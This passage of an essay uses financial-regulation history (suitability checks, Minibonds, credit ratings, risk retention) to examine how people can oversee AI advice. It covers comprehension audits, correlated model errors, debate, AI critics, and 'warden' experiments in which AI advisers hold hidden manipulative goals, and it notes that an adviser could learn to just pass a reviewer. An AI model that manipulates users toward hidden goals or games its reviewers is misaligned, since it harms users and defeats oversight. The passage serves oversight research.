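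An overseer can also test whether anyone reads the documents. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms of service required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Almost all agreed, and 98 percent failed to notice the clause. A town could put an equally absurd clause into a draft contract and see whether anyone on the finance committee objects.

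## Matching advice to the people who must judge it

Disclosure leaves clients to work out whether a product is a good idea. A suitability rule gives part of that job to the seller. In the 2000s, for example, Hong Kong banks had to check suitability before selling certain complex notes to households, but buyers reported that the banks skipped the check about half the time.

### How a suitability check works

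The seller first classifies the client, usually with a questionnaire about income, investment experience and willingness to accept losses. It also rates the product, compares the two ratings, and keeps a record if the client goes ahead despite a mismatch. Suppose a bank rates clients and products from one to five. A town that depends on steady tax income gets a two, and the triple-rate swap from the opening example gets a five. The bank should then recommend something else. If the treasurer still wants the swap, the bank either refuses or asks the treasurer to sign an acknowledgment of the mismatch.

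In *Suitability Requirements With Respect To the Distribution of Complex Financial Products* (2013), the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, set out nine principles for selling these products. According to IOSCO, a recommended product should fit the client's experience, knowledge, objectives, appetite for risk and capacity for loss. A product may fit a client in some of these respects but not others. A retired derivatives trader with small savings may understand the risk but be unable to afford the loss, while a rich heir may have the opposite problem.

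FINRA, which oversees American brokers, puts more weight on understanding. Its *Regulatory Notice 12-03* encourages firms to sell complex products only to clients who can evaluate and bear the risks, a standard that already applied to options trading. The broker should describe situations in which the product performs badly, and then consider whether the client seems to have understood. A signed statement from the client does not relieve the broker of this duty. Brokers have to understand the product too, ideally well enough to draw a diagram of what it pays. Before selling it, the firm should ask whether a simpler product would serve the same purpose.

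European rules use two tests. When a firm gives advice or manages the client's money, it must check suitability, which includes the client's goals and finances. When the client chooses a complex product without advice, the firm only checks appropriateness, meaning whether the client has the knowledge and experience to deal with the product. If the client doesn't, the firm must warn them but may still carry out the order. South Korea and Hong Kong are stricter when a client wants to go ahead anyway, according to IOSCO's *Thematic Review on Suitability Requirements* (2019). A South Korean firm needs the client's written confirmation. In Hong Kong, a firm may not sell certain unsuitable derivatives to a client who lacks knowledge of them, even if the client insists.

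### The sophisticated client

Most of these protections weaken or disappear for clients classified as professionals. IOSCO's 2019 review examined how 28 jurisdictions decide which clients qualify. Only seven fully met its standard, which requires sellers to consider a product's risk and complexity. Another 17 had strong rules overall but classified some clients without considering the product. The European Union, for example, presumes that large companies and institutional investors can judge any investment, although they can ask for more protection.

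The review compared written rules, relying mainly on what each regulator reported about itself. Hong Kong was among the seven, and its earlier record shows how far practice can differ from the rules.

IOSCO had warned in 2013 against relying automatically on a size threshold or on a client's own request to count as an expert. During the financial crisis, it observed, some local authorities and municipalities appeared not to have understood the risks they were taking. (Britain nevertheless later used a "sophistication test" based largely on size to decide which businesses could seek compensation for mis-sold swaps.)

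A client's size is a poor guide to whether it can judge a product, because knowledge of one product may not extend to the next. Procter & Gamble could calculate its payments but not its exit price. Gibson Greetings had experience with two ordinary swaps when it bought one whose payments rose with the square of the interest rate, and the first two would not have prepared it for that. Classifying the client and the product together makes more sense. Denmark moved toward this in 2011 with green, yellow and red labels that reflect both how hard a product is to understand and how much an investor could lose.

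### What happened when Hong Kong banks skipped the check

*Suitability Checks and Household Investments in Structured Products* (Chang, Tang and Zhang, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether checks protect anyone. Most of the buyers in the study owned credit-linked notes, which pay interest as long as certain borrowers don't default. The best known were the "Minibonds" arranged by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Series 35, from early 2008, paid 6 percent a year in US dollars and depended on seven borrowers, including HSBC, Hong Kong's railway operator and the Chinese government.

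If any one of the seven borrowers defaulted, the note would end and its owner would lose money. If each had a 1 percent chance of defaulting over the note's life, independently of the others, the chance of at least one default would be about 7 percent. Some buyers of such notes thought they would lose money only if every borrower defaulted, which on the same assumptions would practically never happen.

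Hong Kong's securities regulator required sellers to compare each client's tolerance for risk with the note's rating, and to make sure the client understood the risks. Chang and colleagues describe the check as a formality, one of many forms a client had to sign. Some salespeople filled in the form after the sale. Others forged it, or had clients sign blank paper and printed the form on it later.

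After Lehman collapsed in September 2008, buyers began forming discussion groups, which gave the researchers a chance to find them. From January to June 2009 they interviewed buyers face to face, for 15 to 30 minutes each. The main sample has 221 people with an average age of 55, and nearly half had not finished high school. On average they had put 60 percent of their financial wealth into structured products. In 52 percent of the transactions, the buyer said that nobody had checked beforehand whether the product suited them.

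Unchecked buyers had invested about 8 percentage points more of their financial wealth than checked buyers. The averages imply shares of about 64 percent for unchecked buyers and 56 percent for checked buyers. So even if the check reduced purchases, checked buyers still put more than half of their financial wealth, on average, into notes that many of them didn't understand.

The unchecked buyers also seem to have bought worse notes. Chang and colleagues estimated each note's value on the day of sale from the market price of insurance against default. The average note was worth 5.4 percent less than the buyer paid, and the gap was about 1.85 percentage points wider for notes that banks sold without a check. When they used historical default rates instead, they found no significant difference in expected returns, so the result depends on measuring default risk by market prices.

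### Why the check might matter

Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. Buyers may learn about the risks during the check and decide to buy less, or salespeople may skip the check to close a large or profitable sale quickly. If the second explanation is right, a missing check is mainly a sign of hard selling, and forcing the salesperson to complete the form might not shrink the sale.

Salespeople skipped the check more often when interest rates were high or when more banks were selling the same note. Both conditions probably made the notes harder to sell, which favors the second explanation. The check mattered more for buyers with less education or weaker arithmetic, but this fits either explanation, since such buyers have more to learn and may be easier to pressure.

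One result is slight evidence against the idea that the check works by teaching people what they are buying. Of 206 buyers who answered the question, 146 said the salesperson had described the product wrongly. If the check worked by teaching, we might expect it to help these buyers most, but its effect was about the same for the others.

The banks didn't choose at random whom to check, so the researchers made several comparisons. For each one, the table shows how much more of their financial wealth unchecked buyers had invested than checked buyers had.

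| Comparison | Extra share invested, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 221 buyers, no adjustment | 7.9 |
| Adjusting for the buyer, the note, the bank and interest rates | 7.8 to 8.7 |
| Using the buyer's debts to predict who was checked | 9.8 |
| Matching buyers who were equally likely to be checked | 10.6 to 12.3 |
| Buyers who had not finished high school | 12.2 |
| Buyers who could not answer a question about compound interest | 9.2 |
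| A separate group of 77 buyers of other products | 16.4 |

The most ambitious comparison uses buyers' debts. Salespeople checked buyers with debts less often, perhaps because a lender had already looked at their finances. If debts affect the size of a purchase only by making a check less likely, comparing buyers with and without debts reveals the effect of the check. The two groups had similar incomes, education and holdings of stocks and bonds. But people who buy complex notes while owing money may be more willing to take risks, and the researchers can't rule this out with 221 interviews. Matching has a similar weakness, because the researchers could match buyers only on characteristics they had recorded.

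Memory is a more serious problem. At the time of the interviews, buyers had lost money and the government was pressing the banks to buy the notes back. Those with the most at stake had the strongest reason to say, or sincerely remember, that nobody had checked. This would produce the same pattern even if the checks had made no difference. Chang and colleagues reply that 48 percent of buyers said the bank had checked, which shows that buyers weren't all telling the same story. They add that 23 people interviewed twice gave identical answers both times, but those people could have been consistently wrong.

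The sample also leaves out anyone who went through a check and then bought nothing. If there were many such people, the true effect of checking is larger than these estimates. The study therefore moderately supports the idea that checks help, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the 8 points a strictly enforced check would remove.

### Deciding who may rely on an AI system

An organization can follow the same steps with AI advice by deciding who may act on a system's recommendations, for which tasks, and who may grant exceptions.

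Rating the adviser is harder with AI than in finance, because a note's formula doesn't change after the sale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A rating from one office may therefore not hold in another, and an organization should rate the adviser again when the task or the model changes.

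AI advice could also weaken the protection that existing rules provide. If the AI system recommends the swap and the treasurer orders it from a bank that gave no advice, the bank might owe the town only the weaker appropriateness check in Europe. Hong Kong has closed part of this gap. Since July 2019, online platforms there have had to ensure that every trade in a complex product is suitable, including trades the client requests without advice.

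People ask for advice because they don't understand something, so an expert adviser would have little to add if matching required them to understand the advice fully. FINRA expects clients to grasp a product's essential features and risks, but not to know how to price an option. The treasurer similarly needs to know what the contract could do to the town's budget, though not how the AI system arrived at the recommendation.

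### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a much stricter version of this idea for companies that use AI to do AI research. Their comprehension audits test whether the people who approved a piece of work understand it. The work might be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change in how the company trains a model.

Independent auditors study the work before notifying the team responsible, then call the team at short notice to a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, that resembles a thesis defense. The team may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyze the work or answer questions. It must show that it thoroughly understands the design, the way the software behaves and the decisions behind it, and that it knows the results well. It need not explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field can explain. No member has to know everything,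 but someone on the team must be able to answer questions on each important point.

A team fails if it has a single critical gap or gives a pattern of weak answers about a central part of the work. The company must then pause every release that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team closes the gap and the auditors verify that it has. The same pause applies to a team that doesn't hold the meeting in time, until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team with only smaller gaps passes on the condition that it closes them by a deadline.

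Most of the financial rules let a client override a failed check with a signature, but a team cannot override a failed audit. It can appeal, though the pause stays in force during the appeal. The auditors also grade what people understood when they approved the work, and the team must say if it learned an answer later. This rule is meant to prevent teams from passing a check with what they learned after approval, much as Hong Kong's salespeople could complete a check after the sale.

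The auditors can't examine everything. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. If only 5 percent would fail, 17 audits would find no failures about 40 percent of the time, and the company would need 90 to reach 99 percent.

No company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are immature. Much would depend on what an auditor considers critical. Auditors who rely on the company for money or access might also hesitate to stop a release. A pass does not show that the work is safe, because a team can understand its work thoroughly and still have made a dangerous choice.

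### Good answers without understanding

An organization can't replace such tests by judging overseers on their results, because someone can get good answers from an AI system without being able to tell when it is wrong. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant did much better on specialized questions than they did alone, but that improvement doesn't by itself show that they could spot the assistant's errors.

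Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues summarize, ran randomized experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find bugs, and it did not save significant time on average. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less and felt less ownership of the essays.

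The developers in these experiments were learning a skill, while the treasurer has to accept or reject a recommendation. Still, the experiments suggest that regular use of an AI system may weaken the skills a person needs to supervise it. Finance doesn't have this problem in the same form, because buying a Minibond doesn't make anyone worse at understanding Minibonds. If AI use does weaken these skills, a test that an overseer passed two years ago may no longer be good evidence of their ability.

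Accountability may help people judge AI advice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The prospect of an audit could have the same effect, even on people who are never audited.

### What European law will require

*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Another article requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues point out that that article doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

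These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and justice, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems that public authorities use have until August 2, 2030 to comply if they are on the market before the rules take effect. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

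The same law weakened a broader duty. Until then, every organization that developed or used AI had to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. Now it must take measures to support their "AI literacy", but it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden, especially on smaller businesses. An organization could presumably comply by offering a course without checking what anyone learned.

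Gardhouse and colleagues add that many AI agents won't count as high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. Advice to a town about its debts doesn't appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Who gets protection under the Act therefore depends little on how hard the advice is to judge. IOSCO found a similar weakness in the rules for professional clients.

### Testing the treasurer

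The town can run its own test of the treasurer's understanding before the treasurer signs. The finance committee should write the questions and set the pass mark in advance, and the treasurer should answer without help from the bank or the AI system. The questions should require the treasurer to make predictions, since almost anyone will say yes when asked whether they understand.

One question could be what the town will pay in a year if the market rate rises by three percentage points. The correct answer is $2.3 million, and a treasurer who says $1.1 million has forgotten to triple the rise. Another could be what happens if the bank fails. Owners of Minibonds could have known exactly how a default by HSBC would affect them and still have been surprised by their losses, which came from Lehman's failure and the assets behind the notes.

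If the treasurer fails, the town can ask for a simpler contract or give the decision to someone who passes. If it goes ahead anyway, it should record the wrong answers, who approved the exception and why, and what happened afterwards. The test has become a formality if nearly everyone who fails it gets an exception.

The town should also check that the treasurer completed each test before the decision, since a test completed after signing can't have influenced it. Software could block the order until the treasurer has passed, but then the committee should look for tests completed in less time than it takes to read the questions.

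## Getting a second opinion

If the treasurer fails the finance committee's test, the town can hire someone to review the AI system's recommendation. But a treasurer who can't judge the recommendation probably can't judge the review either, so the town usually needs a reason to trust the reviewer that doesn't depend on understanding the reviewer's reasoning.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Buyers of CDOs relied on credit rating agencies, whose work they could not check. An agency grades how likely a security is to pay what it promises, and a triple-A grade is supposed to mean that a loss is very unlikely. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issued most of the grades. The bank selling the CDO chose the agency and paid it, and a bank that disliked a draft grade could try another agency. According to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by Congress's commission on the crisis, the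 fee for a standard CDO was generally capped at $500,000, while the fee for a complex one could reach $850,000.

To grade a CDO, an agency had to estimate how likely each bond in the pool was to default, and how often the bonds would default together. The commission found that Moody's took the likelihood of default almost entirely from its own earlier grades of the bonds, without looking again at the mortgages behind them. Moody's had little data on joint defaults and relied heavily on judgment to estimate them. An error in the grade of a mortgage bond therefore carried over into the grade of every CDO that held it.

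Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had graded triple-A in 2006. Downgrades reached 20 percent of US CDO securities in 2007 and 91 percent in 2008. Late that year Moody's adopted an estimate of joint defaults two to three times as high as its old one. (A downgrade is not a loss. Ospina and Uhlig calculated in 2018 that triple-A mortgage bonds had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013, but CDOs, which mostly held riskier slices of such bonds, did far worse.)

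The fees gave the rating agencies a motive to be lenient, but an honest agency with the same estimate of how likely loans were to default together would have made much the same mistake. A second agency's grade added little because none of the three agencies gave much weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. Banks could also run the agencies' rating software and adjust a pool of loans until it just passed. An AI adviser could similarly learn to just pass review if its developer trains it against the same model that will later review its advice.

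### A representative for the town

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the crisis, tried to get public bodies a better reviewer. Under rules that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted in 2012, a dealer that advises a town, a state or a public pension plan on a swap, or sells it one, must reasonably believe that the buyer has a qualified independent representative. The representative must act in the buyer's best interests, know enough to evaluate the swap and its risks, and assess whether the price is fair. It can't have worked for the dealer or been recommended by it within the past year.

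Congress had good reason to worry about such ties. Public bodies had hired CDR Financial Products to run auctions for investing their bond money, but the firm took kickbacks from bidders and pleaded guilty in December 2011 to rigging bids.

The rule makes the dealer vet the town's representative. The dealer can tell a good derivatives expert from a bad one much better than the town can, but it has little reason to want a demanding one, and it may rely on written statements from the town and the representative. The representative can also be a town employee, so a treasurer who knows something about swaps could review a swap they had picked themselves. The dealer must consider the representative's knowledge and ties, but not whether the representative has ever caught a bad swap.

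### The buyer who loses first

Commercial mortgage securities have a reviewer with money at stake. A bank pools loans on offices, hotels and shopping centers and sells the pool in slices. The buyer of the riskiest slice, known as the B-piece, bears the first losses. Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of loans and the B-piece covers the first $30 million of losses. If a $10 million loan loses half its value, the B-piece buyer loses $5 million and the owners of the other slices lose nothing. Those owners may be unable to judge the loans, but the B-piece buyer can, and will be the first to lose money if that judgment is wrong.

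*Financial Reform and the Subsidization of Sophisticated Investors' Ignorance in Securitization Markets* (Brown, 2010) describes how the review worked. A typical pool held only about 300 loans, averaging close to $6 million each. The B-piece buyer could study the file on every loan and send people to every property, and its contract let it remove loans from the pool. The rating agencies reviewed the ten or twenty largest loans and a random sample of the rest.

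When a B-piece buyer had a loan removed from a pool, the bank was left with a loan it had usually borrowed money to buy. According to *The Commercial Real Estate Bubble* (2013), the threat of removal made banks careful about which loans they put into a pool. There were few B-piece buyers before 2004, so a bank that disliked one buyer's demands could not easily find another.

Then CDOs began buying slices from the reviewers, so a B-piece buyer could collect its fees without keeping its slice. New buyers with less property experience entered the market planning to resell, so banks no longer had to satisfy the strict buyers. Interest-only loans, on which borrowers put off repaying the principal, rose from 47 percent of the loans in these securities in 2004 to 86 percent in 2007. Some lenders counted rents from leases nobody had signed yet. Over the same period, the extra return investors demanded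 for the risk fell.

Lending standards slipped in many markets during those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that resale was to blame. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, provide better evidence by comparing deals. They found that the safer slices were significantly more likely to default when more of the first-loss slice was sold to CDOs within 12 months. Buyers might have sold off the pools they knew were bad, which would produce the same pattern even if their review had been just as careful. To rule this out, they used differences in how easily buyers could get CDO funding, which should have little to do with the loans in a particular pool, and the result held.

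Other investors could not see these sales. They may have kept trusting the review because they believed the reviewer still had money at risk.

This weakens Brown's argument. Brown cited commercial mortgage securities as evidence that sophisticated investors could protect themselves, pointing to a delinquency rate of about 8.4 percent in 2010 and no widespread fraud. But the Philadelphia Fed's *Skin in the Game in the CMBS Market* (2018) described the securities' performance in the crisis as disastrous. The review Brown described probably did work while the reviewers kept their slices.

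Dodd-Frank generally requires the seller of such securities to keep 5 percent of the credit risk. For commercial mortgages, the final rule lets a B-piece buyer hold this stake in the seller's place if the buyer reviews every loan and keeps the stake for at least five years. The five-year minimum would have blocked the quick resales that Ashcraft and colleagues studied.

The stake may consist of the first losses, an equal share of every slice, or a mixture of the two. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2021) report that investors accept a lower return when the stake consists only of first losses. Investors may value a reviewer who loses money before they do, but banks with better loans may also be more willing to choose that form. In the first quarter of 2026, six of the ten new deals that pooled loans from many borrowers used a mixture, according to CRE Daily's *CMBS Conduit Leaders Shift Risk-Retention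 Market* (2026).

Even a large stake can have side effects. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (2025) examines a related kind of security whose sponsors keep all the riskiest slices, far more than the law requires. These sponsors often buy troubled loans out of the pool at full price. This benefits the pool's investors for now, but the pool's reported performance then overstates the quality of the loans, and the losses accumulate on the sponsor's own books. If the market worsens, the sponsor may be unable to keep buying out troubled loans.

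### How often two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the flaws in the advice they check. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the figure is higher:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of flaws that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same flaws. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 percent.

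| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. Three independent reviewers would all miss a flaw less than 1 percent of the time. But if the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5, all three would miss it about 9 percent of the time under a standard statistical model, which is only slightly better than with two reviewers.

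An overseer who treats two similar reviewers as independent makes much the same mistake as the rating agencies, which underestimated how often bonds would default together.

Two reviewers can miss the same flaw because they learned from the same sources, because the flaw is hard for anyone to find, or because neither has seen the relevant material. If the treasurer gives both of them an AI system's summary of the contract that leaves out a clause, neither is likely to discover the clause, however much the reviewers differ.

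### Reviewers built from similar models

The cheapest way to review an AI system's advice is to use another AI system. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often such systems make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

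When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when the two came from different companies. So an overseer who picks the two best models may be picking two that are unusually likely to make the same mistakes.

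Part of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. But neither explanation seems likely to account for why a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An overseer can't always tell from the label whether two models have a common origin.

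Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another by comparing each answer with the grader's own. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from the same company. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A weak reviewer that works this way will reject some good advice because it can't find the right answer on its own.

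Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while the usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference.

These correlations probably overstate how similarly the models reason, because when an event that looked unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human range comes from other research. Still, if two reviewers' misses were as closely correlated as these forecasting errors, the second would catch fewer than a quarter of the flaws the first missed.

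### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

Giving the reviewer a reason to attack the advice, as debate does, may make it more useful than asking for a neutral opinion.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate which of two answers to a question about a short story was correct. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. The accuracy of AI judges weaker than the debaters rose from 48 to 76 percent.

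Much of this gain could come from the quotations, which give the judge facts from a text the judge has not seen. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this using weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, judges did better with a debate than when answering alone. When the debaters were more capable but had the same material as the judge, the results were mixed.

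However, debate consistently did better than consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Consultancy is closer to the treasurer's situation, where one adviser makes one recommendation.

People with strong opinions are harder to help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed factual claims on subjects such as Covid-19. Overall, AI debate improved their accuracy by about 10 percent compared with a single AI adviser. It helped people with mainstream views most, while skeptics who had started out wrong also moved toward the accurate answer, but by less.

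A debate should therefore help the treasurer most with disputes that a passage in the contract can settle. One AI system could argue for signing and another against, each quoting clauses that the treasurer can look up. But if they disagree about the chance of a sharp rise in interest rates, the treasurer would have to decide which model of interest rates sounds better. Obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the faulty step, would make the debate even harder to judge.

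### Critics

A critic is a model that points out flaws for a person to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and describe each bug as if they had just found it. They then rewarded the critic for catching the inserted bugs and for other qualities that raters valued in its critiques.

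Raters preferred the AI critic's reviews to those of human contractors 63 percent of the time for mistakes that the AI system had made by itself. AI critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

A critic is useful to overseers who can confirm a flaw but wouldn't have found it themselves. A programmer who reads "this loop skips the last item" can check by running the code on a short list. The treasurer can confirm that page 31 lets the bank change the formula. But if the critic objects that the bank's volatility estimate is too low, the treasurer has to take that claim on trust too.

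### A warden that warns the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a second model, called a warden, that reads every message between a person and an AI adviser, but not the adviser's private reasoning. After each of the adviser's turns, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a private warning, but it can't block anything.

In the experiment, 120 participants each made four decisions after chatting with an AI adviser. They chose which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four chats, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor fund with a high broker's fee. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser and had no special training.

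Advisers with a hidden goal got their way 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. Their success rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. The 19-point drop for hiring was not statistically significant.

Wardens also made people more suspicious of honest advisers. When the adviser had no hidden goal, the share of people who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points on average. The warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for manipulation. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's existing fear of the worst case and treated honest advice to maximize expected returns as suspect. The harm was less clear for file access, because people who refused access to a folder usually offered to share particular files instead.

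Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If 10 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, then by these figures the warden would prevent about 3 or 4 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, one in 40 is enough. A town that could lose $900,000 a year on a swap, or miss a saving of $300,000, falls between these cases.

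A much larger set of simulations, in which AI models also played the users, suggests that the warden doesn't need to be as capable as the adviser. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded in 34.7 percent of cases without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the adviser. Telling the simulated users to be skeptical also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better. False alarms did more harm than in the human study, lowering honest advisers' success by 14.8 points.

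These results are encouraging, but the advisers had only been told to manipulate people, not trained to get past a warden. The warden also looks for signs of manipulation, so it may miss an adviser's honest mistake about the value of a swap.

### When the adviser is much more capable

A weak reviewer's success depends on how much weaker it is than the adviser. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured this with four games between an overseer and an AI system trying to deceive it. The games were a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden vulnerabilities in code, and a simulated war in which the overseer judged whether a battle plan was sound.

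They described each model's general ability with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how skill at each game depended on general ability, and calculated how likely oversight was to succeed at a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
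| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden vulnerabilities in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated war | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume the overseer can use a chain of models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The chance of success falls further as the gap grows.

Debate's better result is some reason to prefer it when the adviser is far more capable than its overseer, but the ranking could change with other games or rules. The estimates also depend on fitting a curve to the models available in 2025 and assuming that general ability predicts skill at oversight.

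Noticing that a broker keeps pushing one fund takes less ability than finding a vulnerability that a better programmer has hidden, which may be why the wardens did better than Engels and colleagues' results would suggest. The ability gap in the warden study may also have been smaller. An overseer facing a large gap therefore shouldn't count on the reviewer to find every flaw. Overman and Bayati propose a partial remedy, in which an AI agent falls back on a cautious action as concerns from several weaker overseers add up.

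### Reviewing ideas that nobody has tested

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. A review is harder when even experts can only offer an opinion, as with a proposal for research that nobody has done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge such proposals by showing them pairs of ideas for AI safety research and asking which was better.

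Experienced researchers produced the reference answers by scoring the proposals, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the reference answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

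That is about 55 pairs out of 92. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often, so the evidence that the model had any skill is fairly weak. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, that two scored near chance and one below it. A new model may be better at doing research without being better at reviewing it.

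These scores have limitations. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used little computation and could not search the web. The reference answers also record what experts prefer, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. Discussion among the researchers may have corrected some of their mistakes, but it may also have spread others. Until better evidence appears, an organization that asks an AI model to choose between two untested plans should treat its answer as one more opinion.

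### Choosing a reviewer

The town should first look for a reviewer with a different origin from the adviser's. A model from another company is better than a second copy of the adviser, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement may be small. A person who prices swaps for a living, or ordinary software that calculates payments from the contract's formula, is more likely than another model to make different mistakes from the adviser's. The reviewer should also write down its opinion before seeing the adviser's, or it may adopt the adviser's assumptions.

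The reviewer should have the same material as the adviser. To review the town's swap, it needs the whole contract, the terms of the existing bonds and the town's budget. It also needs to be able to seek more information, as B-piece buyers did when they sent people to look at a building.

A reviewer should lose something if it approves bad advice, and the town should check whether the reviewer can pass that loss on. A consultant's promise to cover part of the damage is worth little if the contract caps it at the fee or the consultant is uninsured. An AI model has no money to lose, so the company that sells the review would have to make the promise.

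The best evidence that a reviewer is reliable is a record of catching deliberately planted errors. The town could ask a derivatives trader to prepare 50 sample contracts with one serious flaw in each, such as a wrong multiplier in a table of payments or a clause that lets the bank change the formula. The town should also include sound contracts, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every flaw. The treasurer can then use the trader's answers to count how many flaws the reviewer caught and how many sound contracts it rejected.

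The same test shows whether a second reviewer is worth its fee. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 of the 50 flaws. If their mistakes are independent, about 2 flaws should be missed by both. If both miss the same 6, the correlation between their mistakes is about 0.5, and the town would probably gain more by replacing one of them with a different kind of reviewer than by hiring a third. Fifty contracts give only a rough estimate, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The town should therefore add any real mistake it later discovers to the next test.

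## Changing what the adviser is rewarded for

Finding out how the adviser is paid may take only one question, while testing a reviewer requires a derivatives trader to prepare sample contracts. If a salesperson earns $40,000 when the town signs the swap and nothing when it keeps its old arrangement, the treasurer can tell which answer the salesperson prefers without understanding interest rates.

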